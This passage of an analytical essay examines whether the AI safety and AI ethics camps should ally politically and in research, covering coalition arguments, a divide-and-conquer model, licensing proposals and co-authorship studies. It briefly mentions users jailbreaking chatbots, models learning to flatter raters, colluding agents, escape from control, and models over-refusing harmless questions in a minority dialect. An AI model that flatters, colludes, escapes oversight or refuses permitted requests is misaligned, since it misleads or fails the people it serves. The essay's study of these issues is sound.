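Häggström also wants the two camps to unite, but against accelerationists. He describes a three-sided debate in which people have suggested every possible alliance of two against one. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell teamed up, somewhat awkwardly, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark to argue that AI posed no existential risk. Émile Torres groups the safety camp with the accelerationists, because both come from the TESCREAL movements and ultimately want superintelligence. Häggström thinks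 it more natural to group ethics with safety, because both want developers to be careful and accelerationists play down both sets of concerns. When his essay appeared as a book chapter in 2026, he still concluded in the abstract that if there must be a conflict, it makes more sense for the two camps to join forces against accelerationists.

Häggström ends by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who called for an alliance in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already tricked the chatbot into writing racist slurs and explaining how to make methamphetamine. Alexander thought that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared AI would kill them had the same problem, that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

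These arguments can lead to opposite recommendations, even though they sound the same. If OpenAI learned to make its models do exactly what the company wants, that would solve Alexander's problem but make Futerman's worse, because an unaccountable company would have a more obedient machine. The arguments also have different implications for a company like Anthropic. For Futerman, any company racing to build AGI is the opponent, even if it publishes good safety research. Häggström's opponent is a set of opinions, so Dario Amodei could be an ally when he asks for a slowdown and an opponent when his company releases a more powerful model.

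*The current AI strategic landscape*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts governments among the opponents too. It describes a possible "united front" of ethics and safety researchers, backed by a public that favours more regulation in polls, against companies and governments that increasingly favour acceleration. The alliance would be loose, with members supporting one another without coordinating closely or pretending to be more conservative or more left-wing than they are. The writer, who has spent years in similar campaigns on inequality and emissions, expects progress to be slow at best and expects a shock, most likely job losses, to bring in the public.

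Counting governments among the opponents is realistic about the Trump administration, but most of Futerman's remedies need a government to enforce them. The two camps would presumably have to rely on courts, American states or foreign regulators until voters elected a more sympathetic administration.

By 2026 people outside the forum were also making Futerman's case. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance and data centres are the "symptoms" that people protest about. He thinks the disease is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" gathering enormous power, and that people who fear extinction are fighting it too.

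### When unity pays

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) makes a mathematical case for unity. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter earlier that year. The paper is about jobs, and its "current victims" are people such as illustrators who are already losing work to AI. Its "future victims" are people who will lose work later but don't yet feel threatened.

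The model is a series of battles between a movement to restrict AI, split into *m* parts, and a movement to deploy it freely, split into *n* parts. The side that favours AI is *s* times as strong overall, where strength includes money, people and public support. Each battle matches one part against one part, so the chance that the restrictors win it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *sm*/*n*)

A side that loses a battle gives up one part's ground, which it can win back in the next. The war ends when one side has no ground left. If *x* = *sm*/*n*, and *x* isn't exactly 1, the restrictors win the war with probability

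*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*))

Suppose the companies' side has two parts and is three times as strong as the movement. A united movement wins each battle 40 percent of the time, while one split into two halves wins only 25 percent. The table gives the chances of winning the war in this case and two others.

| Strength of the companies' side | United movement wins | Movement in two parts wins |
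|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the movement's | 88% | 94% |
| Equal | 57% | 50% |
| Three times the movement's | 21% | 10% |

Unity roughly doubles the movement's chances against a strong opponent but slightly reduces them against a weak one, because a movement in two parts can survive a lost battle. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best once the opponent is strong enough.

They then ask whether anyone would choose to unite. In the model, each member who joins gives up an amount *c*, whether or not the movement wins. A member who values victory at *B* should join only if *c* is less than *B* times the increase in *q*. In the last row of the table, that limit is 11 percent of *B*.

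Victory is worth less to people who discount the future heavily. If victory brings a benefit every year, someone with a discount rate of 0.05 would give up about two years of that benefit to join, while someone with a rate of 0.5 would give up about two months of it. Park and Tegmark conclude that short-sighted members don't help current victims even when they need those victims as allies. They also predict that people who think the fight is hopeless won't join, which lowers the chance of winning.

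The model is useful mainly for showing what the case for unity assumes, which is that all the parts want the same thing and keep their full strength when they merge. Suppose some ethics researchers would leave any alliance that included effective altruists, and some safety researchers would leave one that avoided talking about extinction. In the last row of the table, a united movement that lost a third of its strength would still do slightly better than a divided one (12 percent against 10), but one that lost half would do worse (8 percent). Whether uniting helps therefore depends on how many people would leave, which nobody has measured.

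### Whether the companies' power is the common cause

Much of the harm that AI ethicists study doesn't come from the companies Futerman names. A council may write its own software to flag benefit fraud, or a police force may buy face recognition from a small supplier. Someone wrongly accused by either system faces an unaccountable institution, but not OpenAI. Futerman could answer that the big companies' hype encourages these institutions to trust machines. This is probably true of many offices that bought chatbots after 2022, but police forces were using biased software long before ChatGPT.

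Governments complicate the case on the safety side too, because an army could build its own dangerous AI. Futerman says militaries and governments usually turn to AI because of hype from the same few companies, so he would expect less military AI if those companies were weaker. But a company's power can also restrain a government. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon over the use of its model because it was rich and hard to replace. A less powerful company might have given in sooner, which an ethics researcher who opposes military AI might not welcome.

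Models that anyone can download fit the argument even less well. When a company publishes one, it gives up most of its control over who uses it and how. If concentrated power were the whole problem, this would be good news. Some ethics researchers welcome open models because outsiders can inspect them and small organisations can adapt them. Safety researchers worry that criminals can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once copies exist. Futerman sides with the safety researchers, since he lists enthusiasts who want to open-source everything among the threats to both camps. He may be right that they are a threat, but not because they concentrate power.

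Competition law, one of the tools he proposes, raises the same problem. Splitting OpenAI into three companies would leave each with less power over the public, but the three might then race to release the next model. Amodei has asked rival companies to slow down together, but competition authorities may object to such an agreement.

In the comments on *We are fighting a shared battle*, David Mathers disputed the claim that AI's capabilities don't matter. He argued that if the models are only parrots, the expected harm is much smaller, and the benefits of developing them may outweigh it. He gave the example of wind farms, which harm wildlife but aren't bad overall just because of that. He also argued that the danger of AI in nuclear command is a reason to keep it out of nuclear command, not a reason to block AI in general. Futerman answered that he was writing for people who already thought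 the risks were too high, and that once they agreed on that, their reasons hardly mattered.

That answer preserves the coalition but weakens the argument. Two people can agree that the present risks are too high but disagree about how much to give up to reduce them. Someone who fears extinction might ban the next generation of models even if it would cure diseases, while someone who fears biased hiring software has no reason to ban such a model and may only want employers to stop using the software. Both oppose the companies' present conduct, but the alliance would have to decide what to ask for.

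Both camps want to cool the hype, but they mean different things by it. To many ethics researchers, hype is the claim that AI is extremely powerful, and they counter it by pointing out AI's mistakes. Safety researchers want investors to calm down, but they need the public to believe that AI is or soon will be extremely powerful. Park and Tegmark suggest that scepticism has even hurt the people it was meant to protect. In 2022, they say, many illustrators heard that AI art was overrated and decided to wait. A year later, the pictures were far better and some artists had lost their income. The paper's examples of this attitude include a post by Emily Bender promoting a podcast episode about whether AI art is really art.

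This evidence consists of a few social media posts, and Bender was asking what counts as art, not whether companies would buy it. But the disagreement is real. The two camps could perhaps agree on the narrower aim of making companies let independent researchers check their claims. Neither camp would have to persuade the other first, since ethics researchers would expect the checks to show that models are worse than advertised, while safety researchers would expect some checks to show that models are more dangerous.

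### A licence to train large models

A specific law makes the agreements and disagreements easier to see. Suppose a government required a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. This would serve Futerman's aim of slowing research, because companies would have to wait for a decision. It would also increase scrutiny, since an official would have to explain publicly why the model should exist. It might not reduce the hype, because a company could boast that its next model was powerful enough to need a licence.

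The details would divide people more. The table shows what a typical member of each camp would probably want, though many researchers would disagree with their own camp's column.

| Question | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence? | Anyone training a very large model | Anyone whose system makes important decisions about people, whatever its size |
| What must they show? | That the model won't help with serious attacks or escape control, and that thieves can't copy it | That they obtained the data lawfully, treated data workers decently and tested for bias |
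| Who decides? | Technical experts | Experts together with people the system would affect |
| How many licences? | Few, so that inspectors can watch each holder | Enough that the law doesn't protect the biggest companies |
| What happens afterwards? | Monitoring, and power to shut the model down | A right to appeal and to claim compensation |

Both columns assume a regulator that can refuse permission, demand documents and punish a company that lies. The companies would fight hard against such a regulator, so the two camps have good reason to campaign for one together.

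The two camps' licences would treat the welfare office differently. A program that flags fraud might learn from 200,000 old claims on an ordinary computer, which would put it far below the threshold for the safety camp's licence. That licence would therefore do nothing for the people the program wrongly accuses. The ethics camp's licence would cover the program, along with thousands of other small systems, and might leave the inspectors too busy to watch the few models that worry the safety camp.

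The natural compromise is a bill in two parts, with a licence for training large models and a right to appeal against automated decisions. Suppose 28 of 100 legislators care mainly about catastrophe and 26 others mainly about present harms. Neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have 54 votes. The bill still fails if four of them dislike the other group's half enough to vote no. If it passes with money for 100 inspectors, the camps will compete again over where to send them, but both will be better off than with no inspectors.

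### Objections from the safety side

Some effective altruists fear that a broad coalition would make its members think less clearly. A commenter under Futerman's essay worried that safety researchers would stop saying things that their allies in AI ethics might find strange. Another replied that this was probably a real drawback, but that a coalition also brings in knowledge its members lack, so the overall effect was not necessarily bad. Futerman said he wanted the camps to work together more than they did, but not on everything or all the time.

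The downside of an alliance probably depends on what the allies have to sign. A joint report on how dangerous AI is would pressure everyone to blur their estimates, but a joint demand for a regulator would not, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent can sign it alongside someone who puts it at zero. PauseAI US takes roughly this second approach. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions.

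Some also fear that the alliance would drop extinction from its demands as soon as it became inconvenient. The writer Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement would do this, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, may not be good policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm an alliance with wider anti-AI groups. He cited the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

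McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Transformer adds that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so without allies it might never get into a bill. This is a good argument for joining some coalition, but it doesn't answer Leicht. A cause that ranks last with the public also has little bargaining power inside a coalition, unless it brings something the others need, such as money or technical experts.

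Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement can tolerate bitter internal disagreements because its members agree on one goal, to slow and reverse heating. Burning less fuel can satisfy both campaigners against traffic fumes and campaigners for the Arctic. She wasn't sure that AI safety and ethics groups could find such a goal, though she thought regular meetings might help. A biased hiring program and an escaped agent don't have a common cause, unless it is the companies' power, and not every harm depends on that.

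Funding is also in dispute. Forum members who discussed helping ethics researchers asked whether effective altruists would fund work on present harms because it was the best use of the money, or to win sympathy from people whose votes and signatures they needed. Recipients will probably notice if the aim is to win their sympathy. By the movement's own principles, a donor should prefer malaria nets unless the ethics work does more good.

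Effective altruists can reduce this problem, though not remove it, if they oppose concentrated power for its own sake. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a 2025 memo, asks the movement to make a good transition to advanced AI part of its identity, and lists the concentration of power among people as one area to work on. A donor who accepts this could fund a lawsuit against an AI company and would want it to succeed even if it earned no gratitude from ethics researchers. That donor still wouldn't have a reason to fund research on biased loan decisions.

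### Objections from the ethics side

Ethics researchers have reason to fear that an alliance would use them. Its safety members would probably have a few large donors and an agreed list of demands, while its ethics members would bring public sympathy and credibility with civil rights groups. The alliance could put a wrongly arrested man on stage, then use its private meetings to ask for tests of superintelligence. Futerman hopes that talk of extinction will mobilise the public, but that wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks such talk is the problem.

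A two-part bill offers some protection, since neither half can become law without the other. Either camp can also protect itself by asking the other to act first. An ethics group, for example, could decline to support a training licence until safety organisations had lobbied publicly for a right to appeal.

Other ethics researchers would refuse on principle, because they hold effective altruists responsible for the harm. If the movement helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, as Gebru argues, then Futerman is asking her to join some of the people who caused the problem to fight the rest. He acknowledges that the camps have "serious personal and ethical problems with one another" but says these needn't become political ones. That is easier for a safety researcher to say, because someone who thinks the other side tolerates racism or treats her as a lesser mind has more to overlook than someone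 whose critics have called his ideas science fiction.

Torres's objection, by Häggström's account, is that safety researchers will want a slowdown only until they believe they have solved alignment, and will then join the accelerationists in building superintelligence. Häggström admits there is some evidence for this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement about extinction and kept racing, and until recently safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing down, for fear of looking like Luddites. But he dislikes where the objection leads. Asked on a podcast what humanity should do, Torres said it was late and there might be little left to do except blame those responsible. Häggström calls this defeatism, and Park and Tegmark's model would predict that people who expect to lose don't organise.

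Even if Torres is right about the safety researchers, refusing to work with them could be a mistake. Five years of their support would be long enough to pass a law, which would remain in force after they changed sides. Ethics researchers who share Torres's suspicion should therefore ask for permanent rights and a permanent regulator, and avoid agreements that expire when somebody announces that alignment is solved.

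Safety researchers' jobs may be a bigger obstacle to an alliance than their philosophy. Many work for the companies that Futerman wants to fight, and some own shares in them. De Simone complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys, although all are in the same race. An ethics researcher might reasonably ask a prospective ally from Anthropic whether he would support requiring a licence that his employer might fail to get.

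Neither camp has to persuade everyone in the other. Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps is a false binary, and many researchers fit neither description. A coalition for a regulator could begin with those researchers, even if Gebru and Yudkowsky continue to refuse to share a platform.

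## Joint research and the distance between the two fields

Researchers who would refuse to join a political alliance may still be able to work on the same problem. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who considers that science fiction could both want a tool that shows why a model gave a particular answer, and they could build it together without signing the same petition or approving of each other's donors. Academics have been proposing this kind of cooperation since at least 2018, for quite different reasons.

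### Reasons to cooperate

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argued in 2018 that the dispute between the two camps, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", mattered less than the difference between researchers who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists are mostly in the second group, so he suggested they could cooperate on winning over the rest of computer science, and on techniques and policies that would improve AI regardless of when it is built. He also thought it would often help to talk about present systems, because AI researchers and policymakers were more interested in them. His division of researchers by motive looks dated now that companies train the largest models for commercial reasons, but his suggestions don't depend on it.

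Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2019 that the camps' problems are connected over time. Today's problems may grow as systems become more capable, and today's techniques and institutions will shape what people can do later. For example, a government that trains inspectors to audit hiring software will have some inspectors when it needs to audit something more dangerous. Bristow and colleagues think both camps already assume something similar, since both worry that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later. But the connection is much stronger for some present work than for the rest. Borrowers need a right to appeal against loan decisions, but that right probably won't help anyone contain an escaped AI agent.

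Part of the trouble is that "near-term" and "long-term" each mean several things. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four questions that the two terms combine: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A study of how today's recommendation algorithms might change politics over fifty years concerns present technology but distant effects, so neither label fits. A summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* even lists race relations and power dynamics among the long-term issues, although ethics researchers would call both their own subjects. Two researchers who answered the four questions separately might find that they disagree about only one of them.

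Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that researchers could leave such disagreements alone. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as judges can when deciding a case. One researcher might want a rule against AI impersonations of politicians to protect voters, and another because a public that can't trust what it sees won't be able to govern more advanced AI. They could draft the rule together but might disagree about a case it didn't settle, such as satire, because they would have to rely on their differing reasons to decide it. This proposal is the closest to Gideon Futerman's shared battle, though Stix and Maas wanted cooperation only on selected projects.

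Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the harms that the two fields study may be connected. In a paper first circulated in 2024, she contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock that it would once have survived. If catastrophes can happen this way, research on surveillance is also research on existential risk.

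Her argument could give safety researchers a reason to read ethics papers, but nobody has shown that such harms accumulate faster than societies repair them. Ethics researchers may also like the argument less than they expect, because a funder who cared only about accumulative risk would judge the importance of a wrongful arrest by how much closer it brought society to collapse.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would rather change what "AI safety" means. Under their definition, the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then count as AI safety just as much as work on rogue agents.

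Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with this definition if they saw it, but don't follow it. They distinguish between a "manifest" concept, which people believe they are applying, and an "operative" one, which governs how they use the word. In practice, safety researchers often reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, a method called conceptual engineering. The choice matters because the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts the public hears from. They conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include people who study social harms.

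A wider definition wouldn't settle priorities, since someone could accept it and still spend nine tenths of a budget on catastrophic risks, believing that this prevents the most harm. The definition also depends on aims, so a company that makes its model more reliable only to increase sales isn't doing safety research, even if it prevents more harm than a team with better motives. Ethics researchers also may not want to join a field that keeps the other side's name.

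### Four ways to treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a sequel to their survey of safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways researchers deal with these tensions.

In "radical confrontation", each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose real differences, such as what each accepts as evidence, but it can also turn into attacks on people's motives. In "disengagement", people stay out of the argument, which lets them get on with technical work but leaves the caricatures unchallenged. In "compartmentalized coexistence", the two sides share conferences and committees but talk past each other. For example, one group might work on fairness and the other on alignment, without anyone asking how the two interact. This can be enough to hold a coalition together.

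Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more "critical bridging", in which researchers state their disagreements openly and look for specific things to do together. They suggest workshops with structured debates between opponents, and evaluations that both fields design. They recommend critical bridging only for research problems. They think merging the communities or their philosophies may be neither possible nor desirable, because separate communities can each pursue their own ideas without watering them down.

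They then counted how often each approach occurs. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read 3,536 papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 for engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and for integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
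| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | about 96% | about 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, and safety papers were nearly twice as likely to bridge the gap. But only about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers were confrontational. Safety papers bridged the gap more often partly because they mentioned the other field more often. Among papers that mentioned it, 4.8 percent of the ethics papers and 5.4 percent of the safety papers counted as bridging.

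The scores behind the disengagement figure can't show whether anyone refused to engage. A paper about training a classifier on mislabelled pictures scores 1 on both scales because it has no reason to discuss ethics. About a fifth of the disengaged papers propose ways to make systems more robust, for example against doctored inputs, but none of the bridging papers do. Part of the safety collection came from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier survey, which includes many papers of this kind.

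"Coexistence" is misleading in the opposite direction. A paper scores 3 for integration only if it argues explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected, so papers with that score are not examples of the fields talking past each other. Together with the bridging papers, they bring the number that connect the two fields' concerns to 131, or 3.7 percent of the total.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. Agreement was weak at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found those persuasive, so the later figures aren't fully independent evidence. They also checked only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model had classified as disengaged. Even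 with no mistakes in that sample, the error rate could be about 3 percent, which would mean some 100 misclassified papers, more than all the bridging papers they found.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the fields by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 that were about AI safety or AI ethics. They gave each paper a score based on 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords:

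score = safety keywords found ÷ all safety and ethics keywords found

A paper with a score of 1 is purely about safety, one with a score of 0 is purely about ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". Roytburg and Miller classified each author the same way by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

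In the study, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were within one camp. The figure would have been only about half if safety and ethics researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, so there is clearly some separation. However, the study doesn't compare this separation with that between other neighbouring subjects, such as machine translation and speech recognition, whose researchers presumably also write mostly with colleagues in their own area.

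Roytburg and Miller also give a figure for each camp. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. It looks like a mistake for the overall figure to be higher than both, since an average should fall between them. But it isn't an average. A tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts once in the overall total, but it counts against both camps in their own figures. Suppose there are 1,000 ties:

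| Figure | Ties within a camp | Ties across camps | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 469 | 169 | 469 ÷ 638 = 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers | 362 | 169 | 362 ÷ 531 = 68.2% |
| Overall | 831 | 169 | 831 ÷ 1,000 = 83.1% |

These proportions reproduce all three published percentages, but they don't include the mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network (2,328 of 4,564). Roytburg and Miller must have either left out those authors' ties or assigned each author to a camp, and they don't say which. If they left the ties out, the 83.1 percent figure covers fewer than half of the researchers and omits those most likely to work with both sides. If they assigned the authors to camps, some ties between people who work on both subjects count as ties within one camp. Either way, the figure probably exaggerates the separation.

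A single keyword can make an author mixed, so fewer than half of these researchers may really work in both fields. Someone with nine papers on safeguards and one that mentions hate speech would qualify. The keyword lists, which Roytburg and Miller give in a preprint of the study, also overlap in meaning. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are safety terms, while "transparency" is an ethics term, so a paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could easily match both lists. Roytburg and Miller have published their data, so somebody could better estimate how many people work substantially on both by counting authors whose scores fall between, say, 0.25 and 0.75.

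The fields look closer in a network that links papers sharing an author. Only 46.5 percent of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few people who write in both fields.

According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim covers authors. It measures connections by shortest paths. If Ann and Carla have each written with Ben but not with each other, Ben is on the shortest path between them. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 228 people, are on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers.

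Nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. *What holds AI safety together?*, in which doctoral students in social science analysed 200 safety papers, found the same pattern within AI safety. A small group of researchers with several affiliations held the network together, though the students were still asking readers to help check their data.

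Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the top 1 percent's share of the paths fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1 percent of this network is only about 46 people, and the share also fell to zero when the labels were assigned at random.

The number of steps between researchers is better evidence of separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. But according to a fuller table in the preprint, 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers are connected at that distance, and only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly less likely to be connected to each other within five steps than to safety researchers. AI ethics seems to consist of many small groups, so a safety researcher might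 have trouble finding a single ethics community to work with.

The study may also make the fields look closer than they are. It excludes preprints, so it misses safety researchers who publish only in that form or on forums such as LessWrong. These researchers probably have less contact with AI ethics than those who attend the same conferences as ethics researchers.

### Shared problems and missing ones

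Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared what the two fields study, since researchers can work on the same problem without writing papers together. They used 1,775 papers from the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT and 1,780 from their safety collection, which they had expanded with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They listed 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories from the combined lists. They counted an overlap when, for instance, an ethics paper received a category from the safety list.

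They found seven risks that both fields study, including opaque models, poor benchmarks, undisclosed training data, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations that a rejected loan applicant can use, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it. Both groups also study what happens when a model meets data unlike its training data. If a hospital buys diagnostic software developed at another hospital, a safety researcher could test whether it makes more mistakes at the new hospital, and an ethics researcher could use the same results to check which patients the mistakes affect.

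The clearest overlap between the two fields is in research on how to find out what people value and make AI respect it. One common method, reward modelling, trains a model to predict which answers people prefer. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, a developer who trains an AI to give the more popular answer will disappoint 40 people. If they are the same 40 every time, perhaps because they belong to a religious minority, the AI's answers will consistently go against their preferences. An ethics researcher would ask how the developer chose the raters and whether the AI should give everyone the same answer. A safety researcher would worry that the AI had learned to flatter the raters. They could investigate both problems with the same raters and model.

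The two fields also argue most about this subject. Normative and moral reasoning appears in about 31 percent of both bridging and confrontational papers, but in only 10 percent of disengaged ones. Reward modelling appears in 25 percent of bridging papers, 38 percent of confrontational papers and about 10 percent of disengaged ones. Researchers in the bridging papers use a safety technique to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow, while those in the confrontational papers doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. An organiser who wants the fields to meet should therefore probably choose this topic, but should expect disagreement.

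Other subjects appear almost entirely in one field's papers. Only ethics papers give much attention to people's ability to challenge automated decisions, data collection without consent, or software that manages workers. Safety papers are almost alone in discussing agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

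Some of this is a sensible division of labour, since a specialist in self-improving systems has little need to study facial recognition. But other gaps look like missed opportunities. If landlords let AI agents set rents, for example, collusion between the agents could affect tenants, and tenants' groups could help researchers decide what to look for.

The fields may be moving closer. Ethics researchers have recently taken up jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in its training data), which used to be safety subjects. Some safety researchers have called for a "sociotechnical" approach that studies institutions and users as well as models, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this may explain why safety papers coexist with ethics more often. But researchers can take up another field's subjects without working with that field,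 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that they may rediscover its ideas without citing them.

Their map of subjects is less reliable than it looks because one person categorised all the papers, using only titles and abstracts. The annotator could have missed, for example, ten pages at the end of a chatbot paper about the people who label the training data. Shuffling the papers and categories guards against fatigue and habit, but not against the annotator's own idea of what counts as a governance problem. A second person would need to categorise a few hundred of the papers independently to show how much the results depend on who categorises them.

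### A common association and common tests

Both pairs of researchers place some hope in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a recently founded professional body that tries to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They praise the association as an "inaugural act of unification", but note that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call separate tracks with no interaction coexistence rather than bridging.

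Roytburg and Miller want the association to run joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint doctoral programmes, shared standards for peer review and red-teaming across disciplines. Authors could satisfy a joint authorship rule by adding a colleague's name, so the mixed reviewers would probably matter more. A safety researcher who has to convince an ethics reviewer, or vice versa, can't rely on assumptions accepted in only one field.

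Another proposal is a shared benchmark that tests whether a model resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, but also refuses 2 percent of harmless questions in standard English and 12 percent of the same questions in a minority dialect. It might pass a test of resistance to jailbreaks, but the shared benchmark would show that it refuses harmless questions six times as often when they are in the dialect. Developers might then have to find a better filter, or accept a few more successful jailbreaks in order to treat speakers of the dialect fairly. The benchmark would make this tradeoff hard to overlook, but developers would still have to decide how many jailbreaks to accept.

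Roytburg and Miller also think each field could use the other's methods. Interpretability tools from AI safety could help ethics researchers audit a program, for instance by showing whether a welfare office's fraud detector relies on postcodes. Ethics researchers could teach safety researchers how to consult the public about the "human values" that AI is supposed to follow. These exchanges seem more promising than a general call for unity, because each side would get something it already wants.

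People who work in both fields could also help the camps understand each other. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose views cut across the usual division and who can explain each group to the other. If a safety researcher who has also published on racial bias tells colleagues that a criticism from the ethics side is sound, they are less likely to dismiss it as hostility. Even if Roytburg and Miller's keywords exaggerate the number of such people, there are probably enough for many workshops.

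### Money, politics and values

Neither study measures what the two camps argue about most bitterly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main causes of confrontation, but they left these out, along with moral and political philosophy, because studying them would require different methods.

Roytburg and Miller draw a stronger conclusion than their evidence allows. Because the fields have topics in common but few shared papers, they suggest that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", and they name separate funding streams as one cause. But their network contains no information about funding, and people who study the same topic may still disagree about why it matters. For example, two interpretability researchers might never collaborate because one of them thinks nobody should build the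 model they would be studying.

Funding would be the easiest of these to add. Many papers name their funders, so researchers could compare authors funded by Coefficient Giving, AI companies, public agencies and foundations such as Ford. If authors with public grants worked with the other field as rarely as the rest, funding would be a less convincing explanation for the gap. The comparison would need to match authors by subject, since a funder may support topics that have little to do with the other field.

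Who pays researchers also affects proposals for cooperation. Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon. Ethics researchers who regard the AI companies as the opponent may reasonably wonder whether cooperation would weaken their criticism, though her employment doesn't make her argument wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise this danger and say that confrontation may be more useful when compromise would weaken regulation or let companies use ethics or safety as a cover.

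Joint research can also have political effects that the researchers don't intend. A better method for explaining a model's decisions might help a claimant challenge a welfare office, but it might also help the supplier sell the software to more offices. A researcher who wants the software made fairer would probably accept that, while one who wants welfare offices to stop using it might not. The two could then disagree about whether to publish the method, even though they agree that it is accurate.

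Differences in values are harder to resolve. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár ask whether researchers could place bias in current AI systems and a future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and shrinking human agency. This might help with some disputes, but the fields will sometimes recommend incompatible things. For example, an ethics researcher might want a company to publish its training data so that artists can find their stolen work, while a safety researcher wants to keep part of the data secret because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They might agree to let approved inspectors search all the data on the artists' behalf. But more joint research wouldn't settle the dispute if the dangerous material were somebody's work, or if the artists didn't trust the inspectors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a systematic way to identify such cases, so that researchers can tell when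 to stop looking for common ground and start negotiating.

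## Red-teaming as common work

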